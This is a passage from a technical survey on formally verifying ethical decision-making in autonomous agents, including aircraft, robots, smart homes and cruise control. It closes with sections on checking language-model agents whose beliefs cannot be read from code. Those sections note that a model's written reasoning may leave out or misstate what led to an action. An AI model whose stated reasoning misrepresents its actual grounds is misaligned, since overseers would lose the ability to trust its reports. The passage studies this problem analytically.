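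One amendment is to allow a dangerous action only when the agent has no safe one. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give the example of requiring that an aircraft "will never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option". This removes the paralysis but doesn't specify which dangerous option to choose. If every option is dangerous, a car that swerves into the motorcyclist complies just as well as one that brakes, so the agent also needs a way to compare dangerous options.

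### Ranking the concerns

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built such a comparison into an agent for an unmanned aircraft. They proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper by the same team, sets out the method in detail.

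An ethical concern is something the agent should avoid, such as colliding with people. An ethical policy ranks each concern, with higher numbers for more serious violations. The concerns and their ranks depend on the phase of flight, because moving ten metres left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air.

The agent uses the policy only in emergencies. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the team assumed that engineers had already tested or verified its normal behaviour. If the agent has no plan for its goal, or has tried its plans without success, it asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it risks violating, and the agent compares the plans by these labels:

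1. It prefers the plan whose worst concern is less serious.
2. If the worst concerns have the same rank, it prefers the plan that violates fewer concerns of that rank.
3. If the plans are still level, it repeats the comparison one rank lower, and so on down.

In one emergency, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
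|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because the worst concern that plan violates has rank 5. The other two plans each violate one concern of rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. Only the power-line plan violates a concern of that rank, so the agent lands on the road.

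If the road were unavailable, the agent would choose the power lines, even though that plan violates four concerns and the field with people violates only two. No number of lesser concerns can outweigh a more serious one, which stops the agent from endangering people to avoid a long list of minor damage. But Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. The agent would therefore accept the near-certain destruction of a power line to avoid a very small risk to people, if the planner had listed that risk.

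### What the aircraft proofs establish

The team verified the ranking in a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent has turned right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder is still approaching. The planner now offers three options. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks the same collision and also violates two lesser concerns. The agent turns left. If the intruder matches the turn, the agent returns to base.

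AJPF explored every case in which the intruder might appear or disappear and each plan might succeed or fail. The team proved one property for each of the four concerns. For a collision with an aircraft, the property is:

□(B concern(aircraft) → B others_violate([aircraft]))

The agent chooses a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every plan it has not yet tried also risks this. For a less serious concern, each untried plan must carry either the same risk or a more serious one. For example, the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground only if every untried plan risks either that or hitting an aircraft. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

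Under these four properties, the agent may choose a plan it believes to be unsafe only if it believes every untried plan has a fault at least as serious. However, the properties do not test how the agent breaks ties. If it chose the emergency landing before the return to base, it would needlessly endanger objects on the ground but still pass all four checks, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

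In the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes three ways the team varied the aircraft checks. The first varied which plans succeeded, as in the intruder example. The second varied which plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. The third used unnamed plans with every possible combination of violated concerns, and is the most general because it does not depend on anyone anticipating the right emergencies.

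All of these proofs assume that the planner's labels are correct, just as the satellite proofs assumed that the planner's routes were correct. In the conference paper, the team had no general planner and wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand.

### A robot that predicts consequences

A robot can also work out the labels itself by simulating what each action would lead to. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot whose "consequence engine" simulates the robot's possible next actions and predicts what would happen to it and to any people nearby. In the experiments, other robots stood in for people, and the danger was a virtual hole in the floor.

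*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rewrites the engine as a program that AJPF can check. The engine scores each predicted outcome 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. It keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans, so the robot may bump into someone to stop them falling. From those, it keeps the actions with the lowest score for the robot, and the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. At least one action always has the lowest score, so the engine never leaves the robot without an action.

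To check the engine by itself, the team gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, which were a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. This gives 16 yes-or-no items and 65,536 combinations. The team proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for all the other actions.

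The team also checked the engine and robot together in a simulated 5 × 5 grid, with a hole in the centre and two humans who might walk towards it. The robot always reached its goal, but the team could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The team did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never believes that the human has fallen in.

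This held for each of the two humans, which surprised the team, since the robot might have had to choose between them. In this small world, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked the robot's path to the second, so it never had to choose. The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculated that the first human never fell in and the second fell in 71.9 per cent of the time.

The physical robot behaved differently. With one proxy human, it prevented the fall in every run. Winfield and his colleagues then added a second proxy human and timed the experiment so that the robot would notice both at about the same time. In 33 runs, it saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

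Winfield found the reason for the 14 failures by watching video of them. The robot had time to save one proxy human, but it started towards one, noticed the other, changed course and reached neither. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the engine ran continuously, so the robot could change its decision every half second.

No one could have predicted this from the proofs, because they concern a rewritten engine, whereas the physical robot added up weighted scores, and in the simulated world the robot could reach any square in a single step. The proof about the engine also covers only one choice at a time. A robot could choose the action it predicts to be best every half second and still save nobody. Rao and Georgeff gave agents intentions partly to prevent such constant reconsideration, and a robot that committed to either person would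 probably have saved more people. Winfield deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people, partly because he thought ethicists should write it.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that the engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot recognise when an action will lead to a situation where every option is bad.

### A verified ethical layer on a walking robot

In the later paper *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues connected the proof more closely to the robot. They wrote the decision module in Python as a BDI agent, used it to control a small humanoid robot, and automatically translated the same code into a form that AJPF could check.

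The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, such as walking to a particular object. The ethical layer simulates each task before the robot carries it out. If every task would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each of which takes the robot to a point where it could intercept the person. The system needs this planner to search for a safer option because ranking only compares the tasks already proposed.

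The module compares tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, not because they are a workable code of ethics. In the laboratory, the robot walked towards danger when ordered to. When a second robot, playing the human, was heading for danger, the first robot ignored the order, intercepted the second and only then obeyed.

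The team verified three properties, one for each law. For example, the module rejects a task that follows an order better than the chosen one only if the rejected task would put the human in more danger.

| Tasks compared | Assumption about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | none | not completed | stopped after a week |
| 3 | they are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

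"Consistent" means that if task A is better than task B, and B is better than C, then A is also better than C. When this assumption was left out, AJPF found runs in which the module never chose a task. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, none is best, so the program selects nothing. The agent is then as stuck as one that follows the veto rule. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that such circles cannot arise, given some basic assumptions about how objects behave in space.

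The completed proofs cover fewer options than the robot had in the laboratory. They cover three tasks, on the grounds that the planner adds three, but the module compared those three with the controller's original two.

### Ten miners

The systems described so far compare options by what might happen, without considering how likely it is. A case from moral philosophy shows why likelihood matters. Derek Parfit proposed it in 1988, and Donald Regan had discussed a similarly structured case in 1980. The version used here comes from *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić, 2013).

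Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, and all ten drown if the rescuers block the other. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the miner who is lowest down. Shaffer adds that, on the information available, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

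| Choice | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if they are in B | Chance that someone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Suppose an agent must never choose an option that it believes will cause a death. The agent is certain that someone will die if it blocks neither shaft, so the rule forbids blocking neither. Because the odds are even, it does not believe that blocking A will kill anyone, so the rule allows it to block A. The agent therefore has to avoid one certain death by taking a gamble that kills five people on average. A permit rule, which allows an option only if the agent believes that nobody will die, forbids all three choices.

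The requirement can therefore rule out the best option and allow a much worse one, which is worse than leaving an agent without options. This happens because yes-or-no beliefs do not represent the 50 per cent risk, and because it treats one death and ten deaths alike.

The comparative rule that Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed as future work does not solve the problem if it compares only the probability that something bad happens. That probability is lower for the gamble. The rule also has to take account of how bad each outcome is, as they recognised. One version allows the agent to choose a only if, for every available option b,

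E(deaths | a) ≤ E(deaths | b)

where E(deaths | a) is the number of deaths the agent expects on average if it does a. The agent then blocks neither shaft, because 1 is less than 5. The rule also responds to new evidence. If the agent assigns probability p to the miners being in shaft A, blocking A has an expected toll of 10(1 − p), which is less than 1 once p exceeds 90 per cent.

The aircraft agent's ranking would handle this case poorly. All three choices risk harming people, so they could all receive the same label, and the agent could pick any of them. If an engineer added a more serious concern, such as "do not risk many deaths", the agent would block neither shaft. But it would still block neither if it were 99 per cent sure where the miners were, because blocking either shaft would still carry some risk of many deaths.

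Andrić argues that blocking neither shaft is right even if the rescuers later learn where the miners were, and that the rescuers would deserve blame for saving all ten by a lucky guess. This supports the 2013 argument that people judge a choice by the information the chooser had. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane also want to keep the claim that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A. Engineers do not have to settle that dispute, since an agent cannot act on information it does not have.

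Minimising expected deaths is also a moral position that people can reject. Andrić mentions the well-known case of a doctor who could save five patients by killing a sixth and transplanting the organs. The rule would require the doctor to do it, and most people think that would be wrong.

### Who sets the ranking

In each of these systems, the designers chose the ranking, and the proofs show only that the agent follows it. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the 2016 result as a proof that the agent selects the most ethical plan according to a specified policy. One proposal is to have the people affected by a system approve the ranking. The system would then be correct as long as it followed the ranking they approved.

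Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that approval is not enough. Their example is a simulated smart home they helped develop, which has to respond to a fire at night. It follows the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the good must outweigh the bad, and nothing bad may be the means to something good. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

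| Action | Result | Total value | Why the principle rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights | People stay in danger | −1 | The total is not positive |
| Start an evacuation in the dark | People cannot see to leave | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights and start an evacuation | Everyone gets out | +9 | Something bad, the lights being on, is a means to something good |

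The principle ruled out every option, including doing nothing, so the house did not evacuate anyone. The electricity bill was the reason it ruled out the only option that would have saved anyone. Each value looks reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them without noticing the problem. The designers had missed it too, and at first they could not agree on how to fix it.

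One could have proved that the house applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore separate implementation properties, such as the agent always choosing the least unethical option according to its theory, from scenario properties, such as the house always evacuating in a fire. Checking scenario properties can reveal a bad ranking, but only in situations that someone thought to specify and where people agree on the right answer, which they don't for many moral dilemmas.

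*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* contains an error that a scenario property could catch. In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and the agent can turn left into some lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as most serious (4) and damage to the agent's own aircraft as least serious (1), but the printed code swaps these numbers. Under the paper's rule for comparing plans, an agent using the printed numbers would continue towards the manned aircraft.

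The paper reports that the agent turned left, so this is probably a misprint. But an agent that really had those numbers would pass every check that it follows its ranking and still fail a check that it never heads for a manned aircraft when it could turn left into the lights.

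## From what the agent believes to what happens in the world

An aircraft with the correct ranking can still steer towards a member of staff if its sensors misidentify that person as a runway light. Proofs about the aircraft's choices do not rule this out. To draw conclusions about the people on the runway, engineers must add environment assumptions that link the aircraft's beliefs to facts.

Dennis and colleagues prefer this to building a detailed model of the surroundings into the check. Such a model also contains assumptions, but they are deep in its code, where the people who rely on the result may never find them.

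### Finding the survivor

For the search robot, AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person if, and only if, they are both in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it is really there.
- The person stays in one square.

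They deduce that the robot eventually finds the person, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees them. An automatic theorem prover confirmed this for a 3 × 3 grid. To follow the reasoning, suppose that the robot never finds the person:

1. The robot then never believes it sees the person. If it did, its correct sensors would mean that they were in the same square, and it would have found them.
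2. By the result from AJPF, it eventually believes it has been in every square.
3. Because its beliefs about its position are correct, it really does visit every square, including the person's.
4. Because the person does not move, they are still there when the robot arrives.
5. Because its sensors are correct, the robot believes it sees the person, which contradicts step 1.

Only step 2 depends on the robot's program. Step 3 fails if the wheels can jam, and step 4 fails if the person can crawl, because they may move into a square the robot has already searched. Step 5 fails if the sensor can miss people, and step 1 fails if it can give false alarms, because the robot may wrongly detect someone in an empty square and leave.

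The assumption about movement is stronger than it needs to be. The program records the robot's new square before the wheels start to turn, so the robot's belief about its position is false during every move. Taken literally, the assumption is therefore false even when the wheels work perfectly. Step 3 needs only the weaker claim that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it is there sooner or later, and engineers could test that claim on a real robot.

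Dropping an assumption sometimes only weakens the conclusion. If the satellite's planner and controls both work, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. Without the assumption about the planner, Dennis and colleagues could still prove that the satellite either eventually believes this or never believes it has a plan for getting there. Both results are about what the satellite believes, so to conclude that it really reaches the middle of the line, engineers also need to establish that it is there whenever it believes it is.

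Assumptions make model checking slower if they are part of the property. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) added them one at a time to a property of the agent that leads the satellites. AJPF took 5 minutes 25 seconds with no assumptions and 9 minutes 22 seconds with four. With five, it crashed while building the automaton for the property, but exporting the program's states to the model checker Spin gave an answer in 9 minutes 13 seconds. The search robot's three assumptions did not slow AJPF down, because the theorem prover added them afterwards.

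### The safe distance between two cars

For cruise control, a calculation links the agent's belief to the road. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that a car never hits the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and its controller obeys certain limits. In their model, positions and speeds change continuously, and the leading car may brake or accelerate at any moment. The following car may always brake. While it is moving, it may do anything else only if the gap d satisfies this condition, rearranged here from their formula:

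d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) − w²/2B

The follower's speed is v and the leader's is w. A is the maximum acceleration, B is the maximum braking, b is the minimum braking that a car can be relied on to achieve in an emergency, and ε is the follower's maximum reaction time.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and ε = 0.5 seconds. In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as it can and stops after 56.25 metres. The follower accelerates for half a second before it reacts, covering 15.25 metres and reaching 31 metres per second. It then brakes as weakly as the model allows and needs another 96.1 metres to stop, for a total of 111.35 metres. The gap must therefore exceed 55.1 metres.

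The AJPF result is that the car accelerates only if the agent believes `safe`. If `safe` is true whenever the agent believes it, the car accelerates only when the gap satisfies the condition. This restriction on acceleration is one of the limits in the proof by Loos and colleagues.

But their proof also requires a moving car to brake at b or harder, not just coast, whenever the condition fails. The AJPF result concerns only acceleration, so it doesn't establish this. The program does have a plan to brake when `safe` disappears, but it leaves braking to the driver if they are already pressing the brake pedal, and a light press may slow the car by less than 5 metres per second squared. To complete the deduction, engineers would have to show that the car brakes hard enough within half a second. AJPF's property language has no way to measure time, so part of that evidence has to come from the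 control layer.

The other assumptions matter just as much. The table gives the gap the same two cars would need if one figure were wrong.

| What differs from the assumptions | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| The follower takes 1 second to react | 77 m |
| A wet road reduces the follower's braking to 4 m/s² | 79 m |

At a gap of 60 metres, a calculation using the original figures would return `safe` in all four cases, so the agent could accelerate on the wet road and still meet the requirement.

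A mistake in the formula would have the same effect. The version that Dennis and colleagues print omits εv, the distance the follower covers at its present speed before it reacts. The omission is probably a misprint, but with the figures above, the printed formula gives a safe gap of only 34.1 metres. If a follower using that formula accelerated at a gap of 35 metres and the leader braked as hard as possible, the follower could hit the leader at about 51 km/h. AJPF would pass the agent with either formula.

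Loos and colleagues extended their result to any number of cars and lanes. Reaction delays do not add up along a queue, because each car keeps enough distance to stop whatever the cars ahead do. Cars may change lanes, but the result assumes that they leave safe gaps in front and behind when they do. A human driver who cuts in 20 metres ahead breaks that assumption and puts the car behind in danger, even though that car never chose an action it believed to be unsafe.

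### A reading of 58 metres

Suppose the distance sensor reads 58 metres when the gap is 54. The calculation returns `safe`, because 58 is more than 55.1, and the car accelerates. The agent has met the requirement, but the real gap is 1.1 metres too short. If the leader brakes as hard as possible, the follower may hit it at about 12 km/h.

The deduction fails at the step from believing `safe` to the gap being safe. Loos and colleagues assume that accurate information arrives within the reaction time, and leave sensor inaccuracy to future work. An engineer can repair this step by adding a margin. If the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 4 metres, the abstraction engine should report `safe` only for readings above 59.1 metres, and it would then reject the reading of 58. Speeds need a margin too, because if the car measured the leader's speed as 32 metres per second when it was 30,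 the calculated safe distance would be 7.75 metres too short.

Cautious assumptions also limit what an agent can safely do. For example, cars that exchange positions by radio need a limit on how long they wait for a message. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, combined verified cruise control with a model of wireless communication. A longer wait makes an update more likely to arrive in time, but it lowers the maximum safe acceleration in the meantime.

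### Belief and motion in a single proof

The cruise-control deduction joins two proofs at the label `safe`, and neither proof shows that the label matches the condition. In *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019) developed a logic that puts both parts into one proof ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). They were motivated by a series of air crashes in which faulty instruments gave the pilots false beliefs.

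The logic has one symbol for the aircraft's real altitude and another for the altitude the pilot perceives. The pilot considers many perceived altitudes possible, and believes a statement if it is true for all of them. A program in this logic can describe decisions, continuous motion and learning. A learning step changes which possibilities the pilot considers without moving the aircraft.

Martins and colleagues use the logic to prove that a simple altitude controller never flies the aircraft into the ground. The controller repeats three steps:

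1. The pilot reads an altimeter that overstates the altitude by less than ε.
2. If the pilot believes that the perceived altitude is more than T + ε, the aircraft starts to descend. If the pilot thinks it may not be, the aircraft climbs.
3. The aircraft flies for less than T seconds, climbing or descending by one unit of height per second.

The important part of the proof concerns descent:

- From the altimeter's error limit, the pilot believes that real altitude > perceived altitude − ε.
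- From the condition for descending, the pilot believes that perceived altitude > T + ε.
- Together, these mean that the pilot believes that real altitude > T.
- This last statement doesn't mention the perceived altitude, so it has the same truth value in every possibility the pilot considers. If the pilot believes it, it is true.
- The aircraft descends by less than T before the next decision, so it stays above the ground.

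In the paper's example, one unit is 1,000 feet, which makes the aircraft descend far faster than any airliner would. If T is one second and the altimeter may overstate by up to 100 feet, the pilot has to believe the perceived altitude is above 1,100 feet. The real altitude is then above 1,000 feet, so the aircraft cannot reach the ground in the next second.

The proof still depends on the environment assumption that the altimeter's error stays within the model's limit. If a real altimeter overstates the altitude by 300 feet, the theorem doesn't apply to that aircraft. The joint proof checks that the margin is large enough for the stated error. If a programmer left ε out of the condition for descending, the third line would no longer follow and the proof would fail. AJPF would still pass an agent that descended only when it believed `high_enough`, even if the abstraction engine calculated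 that label without the margin.

Read literally, the published controller never descends. Its observation step limits how far the perceived altitude can be above the real one, but not how far it can be below. The pilot therefore considers extremely low altitudes possible, so it never believes it has enough height to descend. The theorem holds trivially, as any safety property does for an agent that never acts. An earlier example in the same paper limits the error in both directions, and the argument still works with that limit. With an error of up to 100 feet either way, the aircraft can descend once its real altitude is above 1,200 feet.

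Martins and colleagues acknowledge that an older logic without beliefs could also handle this example by treating the perceived altitude as an ordinary quantity, but they argue that this soon invites mistakes. Suppose a pilot descends quickly when sure of being well above cruising altitude, and gently when this is only possible. In the older logic, an engineer would have to subtract the error margin from the perceived altitude in the first condition, which must hold even with the worst error, and add it in the second, which need only hold with the most favorable one. The new logic lets the engineer write "believes" and "considers possible" directly.

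An advantage of the separate treatment is that AJPF checks the program that will run, with all its goals and interrupted plans, whereas the joint proof covers a two-way choice written in a modelling language. For a large agent, engineers could use AJPF for the plans and the joint proof for the few conditions in which a measurement becomes a label.

### Sensors that are right most of the time

A fixed margin works only if the sensor's error never exceeds it. Many sensors have no such limit, and their makers can say only how often the readings are right. Dennis and colleagues therefore extended AJPF to label each random outcome with its probability and export the result to PRISM.

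One test used an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a potential collision 90 per cent of the time. The agent takes evasive action when it believes there will be a collision, and it believes this only if the radar reports one. PRISM calculated a 90 per cent probability that the aircraft evades whenever a collision threatens. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the agent doesn't believe there will be a collision, so it flies on and still meets the requirement.

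The result is the same as the input figure, so it confirms little beyond the fact that this small program acts on what the radar reports. A fuller model included take-off, an air traffic control agent, and a navigation manager that could tell the aircraft to change heading or land. In this model, the probability of evasive action when a collision threatened fell to 30 per cent. An engineer could not have predicted this figure from the radar's reliability alone. The aircraft did not necessarily crash in the other 70 per cent of cases, because it might have landed or turned away for another reason.

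As with the delivery robot's corridors, the risk over several readings depends on whether their errors are independent. If the radar missed the other aircraft because that aircraft was hard to detect, a second reading might add almost no information.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) builds probabilities into the agent's design. The programmer states how likely each percept is to appear and how many reasoning cycles that usually takes, and can make both depend on the agent's other beliefs. The programmer describes the success or failure of each action in a similar way. Software then translates the agent and its surroundings into a PRISM model.

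The agent can also use this model while it is running. When several plans apply, it uses PRISM to calculate the likely outcomes of each before choosing one. This comes closer to meeting the rule that an agent should never pick an option it believes to be riskier than another. But the comparison relies on probabilities the programmer supplied. If a sensor is 99 per cent reliable in clear weather and much worse in fog, an agent with only the first figure will misjudge its options in fog.

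### Which beliefs an agent needs

An agent doesn't need true beliefs about everything. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) studies when its beliefs are good enough to act on. In her main example, a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the oncoming car is fast, but the two will collide if it is slow, in which case the first car should drive straight on. The first car can see only the oncoming car's colour, but it correctly believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow.

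At a distance, the car's sensor swaps the two colours, so the car starts with a false belief. This does no harm because the car sees the right colour after moving one step forward, before it has to decide whether to turn.

Rakow then supposes that the sensor always swaps the colours. A car that trusts the sensor will turn in front of a slow car, believing it to be fast, so it meets the requirement but causes a collision. A car that did the opposite of what its beliefs recommended would turn only when turning was safe, although each time it would believe that it was choosing to cause a collision. With a sensor this bad, meeting the requirement makes the car less safe. The sensible repair is to change how the car forms its beliefs, so that it treats a reading of "red" as blue and can act on its beliefs while avoiding the collision.

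Rakow proves that a computer can decide whether such a repair exists. The designers supply a finite model of the world, a ranked list of goals, the observations the system can make, what it takes for granted, and a finite set of beliefs it could hold. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each possible belief, it finds the actions that would be best if the belief were true.
2. It removes every move from the world model that no permitted belief would recommend.
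3. It searches the remaining moves for a strategy that achieves the goals whatever the surroundings do.

If it finds a strategy that does as well as any other based on the same observations, it also returns the belief the system should form after each sequence of observations. These beliefs must lead to successful actions, but they need not be true.

Uncertainty can make the task impossible. If the car is unsure of its position, turning may be best in one situation it considers possible and driving on best in another, so the car cannot decide from its beliefs alone. The designers would have to give it a better sensor, more background knowledge or different options.

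*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) uses the same framework to study what a system needs to know and perceive. A combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs is relevant if removing any part of it would make the system less successful. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to know whether people want to cross, but not the colour of their shirts. It doesn't need their exact number to decide whether to brake, but the number may matter if the car's goals include saving time by taking another route.

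This partly solves the problem of agents that meet the requirement through ignorance, because it identifies information the agent needs. But the result depends on the designers' model of the world. If their model of an aircraft doesn't include losing a wing, the analysis won't show that the agent needs a sensor to detect that loss.

### Testing the assumptions

Engineers have to compare a real altimeter's readings with the true altitude to show that it is accurate to within 100 feet, because no proof can show this. Simulations make this comparison only if they include realistic sensor errors. When Dennis and colleagues tested their cruise-control agent in simulation, the simulator calculated whether the gap was safe and passed the answer to the agent. This could expose bad decisions, but not sensor errors, such as a reading of 58 metres for a gap of 54. Engineers could add such errors to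 the simulator, but they would need real measurements to know how large and how frequent to make them.

Physical trials use real sensors, but what they show depends on how engineers count the results. The nuclear inspection robot, for instance, stopped every time it detected an obstacle within its limit. That is good evidence about what the robot does after a detection. To learn how often it misses an obstacle, engineers also need an independent record of where the obstacles were.

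For the car, they could compare each distance reading with a separate measurement of the gap and count how often the reading was more than 4 metres too high. If this never happened in 3,000 independent trials, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it happens less than once in 1,000 readings. But a car that takes a reading every half second takes 7,200 an hour, so even this rate would allow about seven such errors an hour. Trials on dry roads would also provide little evidence of how often these errors happen in snow.

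A car can check some assumptions while driving. With two distance sensors, it could stop believing `safe` whenever their readings differed by more than a set amount. The deduction would then depend on the two sensors not making the same large error at once. Sensors of different kinds are less likely to do so.

The hardest case is a car that estimates distance with a camera and a neural network, a program that has learned from examples. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within a certain range for every image in a precisely defined set, such as all small changes in the brightness of one photograph. But if the network estimates 58 metres for a photograph of a 54-metre gap, a proof that it gives nearly the same estimate for all similar images only shows that it is about as wrong on all of them. To prove a limit on the error, engineers would need an exact description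 of how every scene at a given distance could appear to the camera. Nobody can write one for an open road, so engineers would have to use trials to support the 4-metre limit there.

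## Experiments on agents whose beliefs cannot be read from their code

AJPF checks whether the cruise-control agent believes the gap is safe by looking for `safe` in the program's memory. If engineers replaced the program with a neural network, AJPF would find no such entry. A network chooses actions through layers of arithmetic, using millions or billions of settings acquired in training, none of which is labelled "safe". An examiner can see that the network takes action a but cannot look up whether it believes a is safe (B safe_a), so nobody can check the permit rule □(A a → B safe_a).

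The problem is most pressing for agents built on large language models, which are networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers connect these models to tools such as email, files and payment systems. To study whether such an agent did something it believed to be unsafe, researchers have to use something observable as a proxy for its beliefs.

| Stand-in | What researchers examine | How it can mislead |
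|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether the agent's choices were close to those that would best bring about the harm | An agent with a false belief can make the same choices as one that aims at harm |
| Written reasoning | The text a model produces before it acts | The text may leave out or misstate what led to the action |
| A separate question | The model's answer when someone asks about the action in another conversation | The answer may depend on the wording, or on the role the model has been given |
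| A decoded signal | A pattern in the network's internal activity that goes with true statements | The pattern may reflect something else, such as how plausible a statement sounds |

### Inferring intention from a car's choices

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* sets out a method that uses behaviour alone. An examiner first builds a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. For each moment before a harmful event, a probabilistic model checker then calculates three numbers:

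- P_max is the probability of the event if the agent made the choices most likely to cause it.
- P_min is the probability if it made the choices least likely to cause it.
- P_agent is the probability given how the agent really chooses.

The difference P_max − P_min is the scope of agency, or how much the agent could influence the event. The intention quotient measures how close the agent came to the choices that best bring the event about:

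(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the best possible driving would leave a 10 per cent chance of a collision, the worst would make it 60 per cent, and the car's own driving makes it 50 per cent. The scope of agency is 0.5 and the intention quotient is 0.8. For a sequence of moments, the method averages each number, and in averaging the quotient it gives more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

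In the paper's example, a car on a slippery road hits a pedestrian on a crossing after a parked truck blocked the car's view. The model of the scene has about 120,000 states. The examiner draws a conclusion about intention only if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 is then evidence of intention, and a quotient of at most 0.25 is evidence against it. For the collision itself, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so the car had too little influence for a verdict.

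The method then generates variations of the scene, with a more or less slippery road, a more or less cautious pedestrian, and sometimes no truck. The paper compares three driving programs in this way:

| Program | Sequences examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence that it intended the collision |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
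| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence that it did not |

A high quotient shows that the car chose much as a driver who wanted to hit someone would. It does not prove that the car had this aim, or even that it detected the pedestrian. If a car's camera never detects people in dark coats, the car may accelerate towards one and score close to 1 while believing the road is clear. A car whose only goal is to arrive quickly could also score high, because the speed it prefers makes a collision likely. Removing the truck helps to separate these cases, since a car that slows down once it has a clear view was probably unaware of the pedestrian before. But varying the scene does not expose a faulty camera, because the fault is present in every variation. The paper acknowledges that the agent's beliefs remain unknown, and partly for this reason claims only incomplete evidence of intention.

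The result also depends on how the examiner defines a collision. The printed formula counts one whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, so a car 50 metres away could count as colliding with someone standing in its lane. The "or" is probably a misprint for "and", but even with "and" the model counts a near miss as a collision.

The method needs an accurate model of the agent's surroundings and a full description of how the agent chooses in each state. Nobody has either for a language model deployed in an office, so researchers who study such agents mostly rely on what the models write.

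### What models write before they act

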